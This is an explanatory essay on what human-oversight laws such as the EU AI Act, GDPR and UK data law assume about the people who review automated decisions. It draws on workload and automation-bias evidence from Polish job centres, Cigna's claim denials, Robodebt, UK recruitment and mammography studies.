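# What human-oversight laws assume about the people who oversee AI

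## What do oversight laws ask of the person who oversees?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system in use, judges its outputs and can step in. Legislators have made it one of their main answers to the risk that AI systems will harm people, treat them unfairly or make mistakes about them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires it for the systems it treats as most dangerous. Under data-protection laws in the EU, the United Kingdom and California, legal consequences depend on whether a person took a real part in a decision. All of these laws rely on someone, such as a radiologist, a benefits officer or a clerk, to do the work, and so depend on what that person can see, know and get through in a day.

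*Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a hiring manager whose employer uses an automated screening tool. Applicants answer the tool's questions, and the tool scores their answers and shows the manager a red, amber or green mark for each person, along with what the person wrote. The manager was told in training to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

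The manager here is the overseer, meaning anyone with the task of oversight, whatever their job title. Sending a candidate marked red to interview anyway would be an override, a decision to reject, change or reverse the system's output. Accepting a red mark although the written answers are plainly good would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains the AI Act's terms for the two organisations involved. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as the employer does in this case. An AI system is high-risk if it falls within the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, or within certain regulated products. The strictest duties of design and oversight apply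 only to high-risk systems.

### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the AI Act binds providers first. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a text consolidated to 27 July 2026, the design of a high-risk system, including its "human-machine interface tools", must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, and the provider must supply the system in such a way that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do each thing. The obligation falls on the organisations, so an overseer who misses an error does not breach the article.

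The first item on the list is that overseers should be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. For the hiring manager, this would mean knowing roughly what the tool measures, which kinds of answer it scores badly and how often a red mark turns out to be wrong. This knowledge has to come from the provider's documentation and the employer's training, because nobody can learn it by looking at the marks. The Act provides for both, but "relevant" and "properly" leave plenty of room to argue about how much understanding is enough.

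The same clause makes a heavier demand, that the overseer be able to "duly monitor" the system with a view to detecting anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. One unfair rejection looks much like any other rejection. To notice that the tool marks down, say, people writing in their second language, the manager would have to read enough red files to see a pattern, and keep reading them through months when nothing seemed wrong. The overseer therefore needs to be able to see or hear the display, sustain attention, and have enough time. Interface tools help with the first of these, but Article 14 contains nothing on hours, breaks or the number of cases one person may handle.

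Paragraph 4(b) names a psychological effect, which is unusual for a statute. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the output, especially where the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. It takes a few minutes to teach someone about this tendency, but it is harder to notice it in oneself on the two-hundredth application of the week, when agreeing with the tool feels like good sense. The clause is about awareness, and a person can know of a bias and still show it. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

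Overseers must also be able to "correctly interpret" what the system produces. An amber mark might mean that a candidate is middling or that the tool had too little information, and the two call for different responses. Overseers therefore need to understand the scale and know enough about the job to check the mark. They also need to be able to perceive the output. A colour-blind manager may be unable to tell red from green, a problem that falls under the separate rule on accessible design in Article 16(l). The text refers to the "interpretation tools and methods available", which makes some provision for interpretation but not a very demanding one.

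The overseer must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This requires a technical means, such as a button on the screen, and enough standing within the organisation to use it, which formal authority may not provide. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example from Poland. From 2014 to 2019, the country's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, each entitled to a different level of support. Client advisers had the authority to change the classification, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from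 above. Overriding also takes time, because overseers usually have to find a reason to disagree with a score but not to agree with it.

Finally, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Pausing a hiring tool may only delay hiring by a day or two. But when a machine is moving, the overseer has to perceive the signal, work out what it means and act before the harm occurs, and there may be too little time for anyone to do this. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, where no person can correct the action as it happens and people can at most adjust the trigger distances or the sensitivity beforehand. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but sets no minimum time for using it. It does require oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks,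 level of autonomy and context of use", so a regulator could reasonably object to a stop button that nobody could reach in time. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm a match.

### Competence, training, authority and support

The rule for deployers is much shorter. Under Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training cover the need for knowledge, and authority covers the power to act. That leaves attention and time to be covered by "support", which the paragraph does not define. A narrow reading would require only a help desk, while a broad one would include staffing, working hours, technical help and someone to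 consult about hard cases. Under the broad reading, an employer who gave the hiring manager one afternoon to review several hundred applications would have broken the law.

The next paragraph favours the employer by preserving "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. An organisation would probably regard the number of cases an overseer handles as part of its own resources and activities.

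A firm limit could arise only through the provider's instructions for use. Article 14(3) allows the provider to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow the instructions. If a provider used them to limit how many applications one person reviews in an hour, the deployer would have to comply. Neither article obliges the provider to set such a limit, and a company whose product sells because it saves labour has a reason not to.

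Researchers who have tried to define good oversight give more weight to time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, lists "the available time and resources" among the organisational factors on which oversight depends. The researchers also assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) of the Act can be read that way, but the detailed list beneath it describes capabilities, and a provider could meet every item without anyone finding out whether overseers catch mistakes.

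### When the duties start

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its recitals, it did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were not in place on time. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier date covers employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

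Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer than that. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool first sold in autumn 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without ever having to meet Article 14. However, older high-risk systems that public authorities use must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to Modulos, a seller of compliance software.

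The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it may still narrow the article's scope. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit certain requirements, including those on oversight, for AI in products whose own safety legislation already gives equal or better protection.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 did change, and for the overseer this is the more immediate loss. Article 4 covers all kinds of AI systems and has applied since February 2025. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, the old duty burdened smaller firms and did not suit every kind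 of organisation. The Omnibus did not change Article 26(2), which sets a stricter standard by requiring people who oversee high-risk systems to have the "necessary competence". But that standard does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the weaker duty in Article 4 is the only one in the AI Act that supports the hiring manager's knowledge of AI.

### Data protection: was a person really involved?

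Data-protection law also affects the same manager. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* quotes the clause, which the UK kept when it left the EU. Whether the right applies depends on the word "solely", but the clause does not describe the person whose involvement would stop a decision from being solely automated. Regulators have described that person in guidance. In a blog post on how it planned to audit AI, the ICO summarised the guidance of the time, which said reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation, should weigh and interpret it, and should have the "authority and competence" to go against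 it.

The UK has since put part of that into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in effect since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a change from a general prohibition with exceptions to a permission with safeguards. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO considers involvement meaningful when a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. It distinguishes this from "human intervention", which its *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains as a review that the person affected can ask for after an automated decision.

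The ICO's detailed guidance still appears to be a draft. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was open for consultation from 31 March to 29 May 2026. One of its criteria for meaningful review, as summarised by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, is that the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still had the heading "Deliver our forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" (ADM is automated decision-making) among its next steps, which suggests, but does not prove, that no final version had appeared. A statutory code of practice will follow. Regulations that came into force in May require the ICO to write one, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026). The ICO was still gathering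 evidence for the code in October, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

California's definition of human involvement is more detailed about what the person does. Under the regulations on automated decision-making technology that the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A manager who glances at the red files does not meet the analysis requirement, whatever their authority. None of these texts specifies how long a review should take.

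The data-protection rules and Article 14 set different requirements. Baum and Laux separate them by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if a decision cannot be made without a human contribution, and Article 22 is widely read as requiring this. If the system produces its decisions anyway and the person can only prevent or change them, the person is a switch, which is closer to the oversight in Article 14. One employee may well hold both roles. The hiring manager, whose click completes each rejection, is a gate for every candidate, and is perhaps also the person who should notice when the tool starts to go wrong. Baum and Laux consider this combination of roles a design problem, and it is easy to see why, since the second role involves checking a process that includes the manager's own habits.

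The legal consequences differ too. The AI Act requires oversight of a high-risk system whatever else the deployer does. A UK employer can choose either to involve a person meaningfully in each decision, which takes the decision outside the special rules, or to leave the decision to the machine and give applicants the safeguards, including the right to contest the result and ask for a human review. Whether a person was meaningfully involved is a question of fact. In the ICO's example, the manager had been on the training and had the applicants' full answers on the screen, but the regulator still held that the red candidates' rejections were "rubber-stamped" and so solely automated.

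The ICO did not think this example was rare. It dealt with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were often making them. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. A manager could weigh up one applicant's answers and decide on another applicant for the same job with a click. This picture of the overseer is less flattering than anything in the AI Act, and it comes from a legal test based on what the person did with each case.

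### Do these laws imagine an ideal overseer?

Critics say that oversight laws assume an overseer who is always alert, never hurried, expert in both the subject and the software, and free to disagree. The adverbs in Article 14 give this criticism some support: overseers "properly" understand, "duly" monitor and "correctly" interpret.

The European Data Protection Supervisor gives the most systematic account of these assumptions. Its 2025 paper lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed or misleading: two about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how people behave. The list can be used as a checklist for interpreting the law, though the paper does not interpret the law itself.

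| Assumption that the EDPS questions | What Articles 14 and 26 provide |
|---|---|
| The system will run only under the conditions its designers expected | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance |
| The system will hand over control in unusual cases | No hand-over requirement |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
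| A decision with a human supervisor is not automated | The duties cover recommendations as well as decisions |
| The overseer has the authority to decide | Deployers must assign people with the necessary authority |
| Human and machine together work better | No duty to compare the pair with either one alone |
| The overseer has suitable means to override | Means to disregard, override, reverse and stop |
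| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Reliance on the interpretation tools available |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Oversight comes on top of the Act's other requirements |
| The overseer knows what to do | Necessary competence and training |
| The overseer is able to do it | "Necessary support", with no limit on load, hours or reaction time |
| The overseer has fitting intentions | Nothing |

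The Act at least partly addresses most of the entries on tools, information and formal powers. It has the least on the overseer's condition and motives when a wrong output arrives.

The phrase "fitting intentions" comes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), which supplies the framework for much of the EDPS paper. It proposes four conditions, all necessary for effective oversight. As the EDPS paraphrases them, the overseer needs the means to intervene and override; access to the information required to understand and evaluate the system's decisions; agency, meaning the ability to override when appropriate; and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair. Article 14 deals with means and information at some length. Authority under Article 26(2) covers only the formal part of agency. An overseer with that authority may still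 not use it, for fear of being blamed if the system later proves right.

Intentions are the hardest to legislate for, and they depend more on the organisation than on the overseer's character. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, in the EDPS's account, had the power and understanding to stop a bad one. Many still processed them without proper review, because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume.

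Several features of the law count against this charge. Lawmakers named automation bias in the statute, so they did not believe overseers were infallible. They placed the obligations on companies and public bodies, gave the individual overseer no personal duty of vigilance, and asked for support as well as skill. The duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so they can vary with the setting. A fixed caseload would make little sense in an act that covers both CV-ranking software and medical scanners. In statutes of this kind, lawmakers usually state the aim and leave the figures to standards and regulators.

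But a proportionality clause can justify lighter oversight as well as heavier, and a deployer under pressure to cut costs will argue that the lighter arrangement is proportionate. Articles 14 and 26 contain no number, ratio or minimum interval that an overseer with too many cases could show the employer has ignored. The criticism is therefore too strong where it concerns judgement, since the Act treats people as liable to be swayed by machines. It is largely right about time and attention, because although nothing in the Act implies that these are unlimited, it leaves them almost entirely to the deployer.

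### The standards that could fill the gap

The missing figures would normally appear in technical standards. Once the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of the Act. European standards bodies have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, was also still a draft when its comment period closed on 16 February 2026. Its title, as given in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), describes it as guidance.

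The published contents list of the European draft includes several topics that Article 14 leaves out. One clause is headed "Reaction timeframe" and another deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters have at least considered the case in which no person could act fast enough. Other clauses cover "Overload and conflict" and the review of oversight assignments. The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories that Article 14 does not distinguish: review after the fact, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. These place quite different demands on a person's attention. Under "Automation bias and human factors", one clause covers awareness of the bias, as the Act does, and another, "Testing for automation bias", goes beyond the Act's wording.

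The headings in the contents list do not show what the clauses require. A clause called "Overload and conflict" could cap the number of cases that one overseer handles, or it could require the provider to note in the risk file that overload may occur. The page numbers give a rough indication of length. The whole part on automation bias and human factors fits on a single page, as does the clause on overload, while the rules for remote biometric identification span three.

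## Who does the overseeing, and how much time do they get?

Until a standard fixes how many cases one person may handle, each organisation sets its own limit. The people it assigns rarely have "overseer" in their job title. In welfare offices they are caseworkers who also interview claimants and keep the files. In recruitment they are managers with a vacancy to fill, and in American health insurance they are salaried doctors who decide whether the company will pay. Social-media companies rely on content moderators to check posts that software has flagged. Many moderators work for outsourcing firms, on lower pay than the platform's own staff and under targets for both speed and accuracy. Moderators whose scores drop too far can lose their jobs, which leaves little room for slow or unusual decisions.

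Organisations have little reason to publish how long their reviewers spend on each case, but two sets of figures have become public. One comes from software that recorded the length of interviews at Poland's employment offices, and the other from internal spreadsheets of the US insurer Cigna that journalists obtained.

### Four minutes in a Polish job centre

Advisers in Poland's job centres could change the profile that the algorithm gave each unemployed person. About a third of the unemployed were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most regular job programmes, and they had no right of appeal (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*). A correction by the adviser was almost the only remedy for a wrong profile.

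The profile came from 24 questions. The software filled in the answers to eight from data already on file, such as age and education. The adviser filled in the rest during an interview, choosing from preset answers that the unemployed person could not see. Each answer carried between zero and eight points, and the score determined the profile, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research.

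Advisers changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to early ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Almost half of the advisers (49.3 per cent) had made such a change at least once, so they knew the option existed. A later count of corrections was higher but still under 4 per cent.

A low rate of correction can mean that a system is accurate, but there was little reason to think this one was. The ministry had tuned the scoring to produce the three profiles in planned proportions, and had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding work. According to *Time to Question if We Should*, a report by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues on a 2020 workshop about such tools, advisers also accepted profiles even when they knew they were wrong.

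Disagreeing with the software took more time than agreeing and drew attention. An adviser who changed a profile had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, while one who agreed did not. Advisers also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. The EDPS reported that some local managers discouraged changes or banned them altogether.

Advisers also had little time. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per adviser. In one understaffed office, interviews took about seven minutes and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. The national average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes at most, which leaves at most 15 seconds on average for each of the sixteen questions the adviser had to fill in. Some questions were hard to answer that quickly. One asked what the person was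 able or ready to do to improve their chances of employment, and an experienced adviser told the researchers that she had to explain it at length. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where both people could easily lose concentration.

The number of overrides understates how much judgement advisers used, because they could also influence the result through the answers they entered. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one adviser would tick "too much competition" if she thought the lack of an address was the problem. Others ticked "health restrictions", and staff in one office made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. HIIG's article describes some advisers who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and many who accepted the computer's result.

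Some of this probably helped people, but it was poor oversight. A later reader can at least see from a typed justification that someone thought the system was wrong, whereas an answer ticked to get a particular profile looks like ordinary data. The official override was not designed mainly to help the unemployed either. The ministry's handbook advised staff that they could change a profile if they sensed that a person's attitude didn't match their answers, which encouraged staff to look for cheats.

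In a later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), the same two sociologists found that advisers were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it, which they attributed partly to policy and to how the offices were organised. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues more broadly that research on over-reliance has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the workplace. The Polish figures support this. Training an adviser to recognise automation bias would not have made the justification quicker to write or removed the green warning.

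### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how Cigna, whose health plans cover about 18 million people, carried out these reviews.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), works from a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each illness. If a claim does not match the list, the software marks it for denial and passes it to a doctor. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Such a list is much simpler than modern AI, but the doctor is in the same position as anyone else who approves a machine's output.

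Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

These doctors had more professional standing than a Polish job adviser, and on paper they were free to refuse a denial. But they would have had to open the file to find a reason, and Cigna discouraged them from taking that time by sending them monthly scorecards that showed how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

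The denials could be wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor finally read the record and found the test justified. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

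Cigna disputes this account, calling the reporting "biased and incomplete" and saying it was "incorrect" that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. According to the company, the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and nobody goes without care because the review comes after treatment. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool (*Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*). PxDx may well approve many claims quickly, though ProPublica could not establish what share. Fast approvals would not explain how the doctors dealt with the claims PxDx marked for denial, and Cigna did not respond to the journalists' detailed questions about the numbers.

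Patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds but takes it from ProPublica, so it is not independent confirmation. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had misunderstood how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. The judge gave Cigna a partial win, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported, but the rest of the case continues. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of a class of patients, with further briefs running to March 2027. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. Plaintiffs in a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut,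 will question the same Cigna witnesses, so sworn evidence about how the doctors worked may come out well before any verdict.

### Which human checks did Robodebt have?

Accounts of Australia's Robodebt scheme disagree about whether anyone was checking its debt notices. The EDPS describes staff who were responsible for reviewing the notices and let bad ones through. But a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the findings of the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, by saying, "There should have been a human in the loop." The scheme changed several times, and each account fits some periods better than others.

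Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had declared, but a mismatch did not produce a debt by itself. Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and a compliance officer checked each one for relevant information, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). BTW Media reports that the 2015 pilots still had a manual stage.

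In September 2016, the department launched an online platform that shifted the checking to recipients. It now expected them to enter their old pay details or get records from former employers, sometimes from many years earlier. If they did not, the system could use income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year.

An invented case shows why averaging income goes wrong. A woman receives benefits and earns nothing for the first half of the year, then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining thirteen fortnights, $26,000 in all. Averaging turns this into $1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the thirteen in which she was on benefits. She appears to have hidden $13,000 of income, although all her declarations were true. A compliance officer who opened the file and saw the job's start date could have cleared up the mismatch in a few minutes.

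Under the online scheme, therefore, an officer no longer routinely examined the file before a mismatch became a debt. People could still ask for a formal review afterwards, but they first had to realise that the figure was wrong and find the evidence. Those who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds. The Royal Commission, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described the automation as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Such software could not detect an unusual case, and the process no longer guaranteed that a member of staff would check for one at this stage.

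Later versions brought back some staff involvement, and the EDPS's description of people processing notices under pressure to meet targets fits those versions better. The department kept using averaging despite heavy public criticism. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Conversation reported that averaging would stay in use, with additional "proof points".

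The Robodebt Royal Commission, which began in 2022, made 56 recommendations, and the Australian Government accepted all of them, some only in principle. One concerns a similar small human check. Staff can mark a recipient's file to show that the person is vulnerable, and the commission recommended that staff be required to contact the person before removing the mark. It also recommended that the agency remove any feature that lets these marks expire automatically.

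Robodebt used plain arithmetic. A more capable system might have made fewer mistakes, but the staffing problem would have been much the same. As long as an officer had to examine each file, the number of officers limited the number of debts, which is probably why the department used to examine only about 20,000 files a year. To recover money on a far larger scale, the department had to hire many more officers or stop having them examine each file.

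### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

Cigna's executives knew how their system worked, but most of the British employers in the ICO's recruitment study wrongly believed that people were making all their hiring decisions.

The employers' belief had some basis. They generally required hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates for the next stage by hand, so every decision did involve a person. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that these managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

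Employers who mistakenly thought they were not automating decisions had not set up the safeguards that the law requires for automated ones, such as telling people how the system reaches its result. A rejected candidate could therefore get neither human judgement nor the protections meant to replace it. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for challenging a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

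Much of this is due to the volume of applications. Employers mostly used the tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career schemes. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. The regulator saw a tension between efficient hiring and real involvement in each decision, most noticeably when employers rejected people. It also observed that the tools "are explicitly designed to reduce human labour".

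The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which contains these findings, describes the exercise as neither an audit nor an investigation. It did not examine what happened to applicants, and it describes managers' habits without timing them. The thirty or so employers who volunteered cannot represent the whole economy, though employers willing to open their hiring process to a regulator are perhaps more careful than most. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

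The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably automating decisions about candidates, and they have committed to acting on its recommendations (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper expects many employers to admit that their decisions are automated and add the safeguards, because real human involvement is hard to achieve when handling large numbers of applications. The EDPS argues that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

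### The staffing arithmetic

To work out how many reviewers it needs, an organisation can multiply the number of cases per day by the minutes a proper review takes, then divide by the minutes one reviewer can spend reviewing each day. That time is always shorter than the working day, because reviewers also have meetings, breaks, emails and other duties.

A hypothetical employer receives 600 applications a day during a recruitment drive. Without software, reading and judging an application takes eight minutes, and a reviewer has about five usable hours in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The employer then buys a tool that scores the applications and summarises the answers, which cuts a proper review to six minutes. The seller promises that two people can do the work.

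| | No tool | Tool with proper review | Tool as the employer staffs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per day | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Minutes per application | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Hours of review per day | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Reviewers needed or provided | 16 | 12 | 2 |

The employer expects to cut fourteen posts by using the tool, but could cut only four if reviewers did the job properly. Cutting the other ten depends on each review taking one minute instead of six, and under UK law a review that short may not count as human involvement. The two reviewers have ten hours between them for 600 applications, so they can finish only by following the tool's score, even if nobody orders them to.

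The two posts would still be too few if many applications took less than six minutes because they were plainly unsuitable. If four out of five needed only two minutes and the rest needed ten, the average would be 3.6 minutes and the employer would need about seven reviewers, more than three times what it provides. Two would be enough only if one minute per application were sufficient. That might be true of a very good tool and a very simple job, but the employer would have to test it, and the promised saving gives it a reason to assume that one minute is enough.

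Proper review is sometimes affordable. At six minutes each, the 10,000 applications in the ICO's example would take 1,000 hours to read. For 100 places, that is ten hours per person hired, which a large company could pay for. Insurance claims are harder because each one is worth so little. If a doctor needed five minutes to review a claim, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours. That would require about 99 doctors, each working six usable hours a day for the 42 working days in the two months. The reported average implies 100 hours in total, less than half of one doctor's time over the same period.

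Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and that "it's not efficient". Before PxDx, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay low-value claims than to deny them, because having a nurse and then a doctor process a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it went on to do so. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. If each conventional review cost even $200, checking those denials would have cost about $3.6 million, more than they would have saved.

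## Do overseers notice when the system is wrong?

Hiring more reviewers would give them more time for each case, but they might still miss the machine's mistakes. Researchers have studied separately whether people notice such mistakes, usually by mixing wrong advice with correct advice and recording how people respond.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A hiring manager who rejects a good applicant because the tool marked her red has acted on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software left the scan unmarked has made an error of omission. The power to override, which Article 14 requires, is useful to the manager, who can disagree with the tool's mark, but the radiologist has no mark to override and must find the tumour unprompted.

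### Why people go along with a wrong answer

One proposed reason people defer to a system is that checking its output takes work and agreeing with it takes almost none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that the harder an output is to confirm independently, the more likely users are to defer to it.

Another is trust learned from experience. Someone who has checked a tool's output a hundred times and found it right each time has good reason to think the next check will be wasted. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. A better system may therefore make fewer errors while its overseers catch a smaller share of them. (Long stretches of watching for rare errors bring problems of their own, which the next section covers.)

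People may also anchor on the first answer they see. A doctor who reads "suspicious" before looking at the image starts from that verdict and needs a reason to move away from it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests that people who form their own opinion first are also at risk of deferring to the AI. Radiology residents in that study reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output, and gave their reasons when they changed something. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, which is what the tool is for. Others trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, and this was the main reason when residents changed only how confident they felt.

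Extra time makes checking easier, but it does little about trust that a good record has earned.

### Radiologists and the marks on a scan

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

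| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers got an average of two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions right, and very experienced readers got five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. Experience helped most against suggestions that were too high. Inexperienced readers followed these significantly more often than either of the other groups did.

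The gap in the table somewhat overstates the damage from wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice. Right advice presumably helped, so the radiologists' unaided scores might have fallen in between. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Clinics would probably soon stop using a real tool that erred so often. But the frequent errors also gave the radiologists more chances than usual to become suspicious.

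*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the level people achieved without AI.
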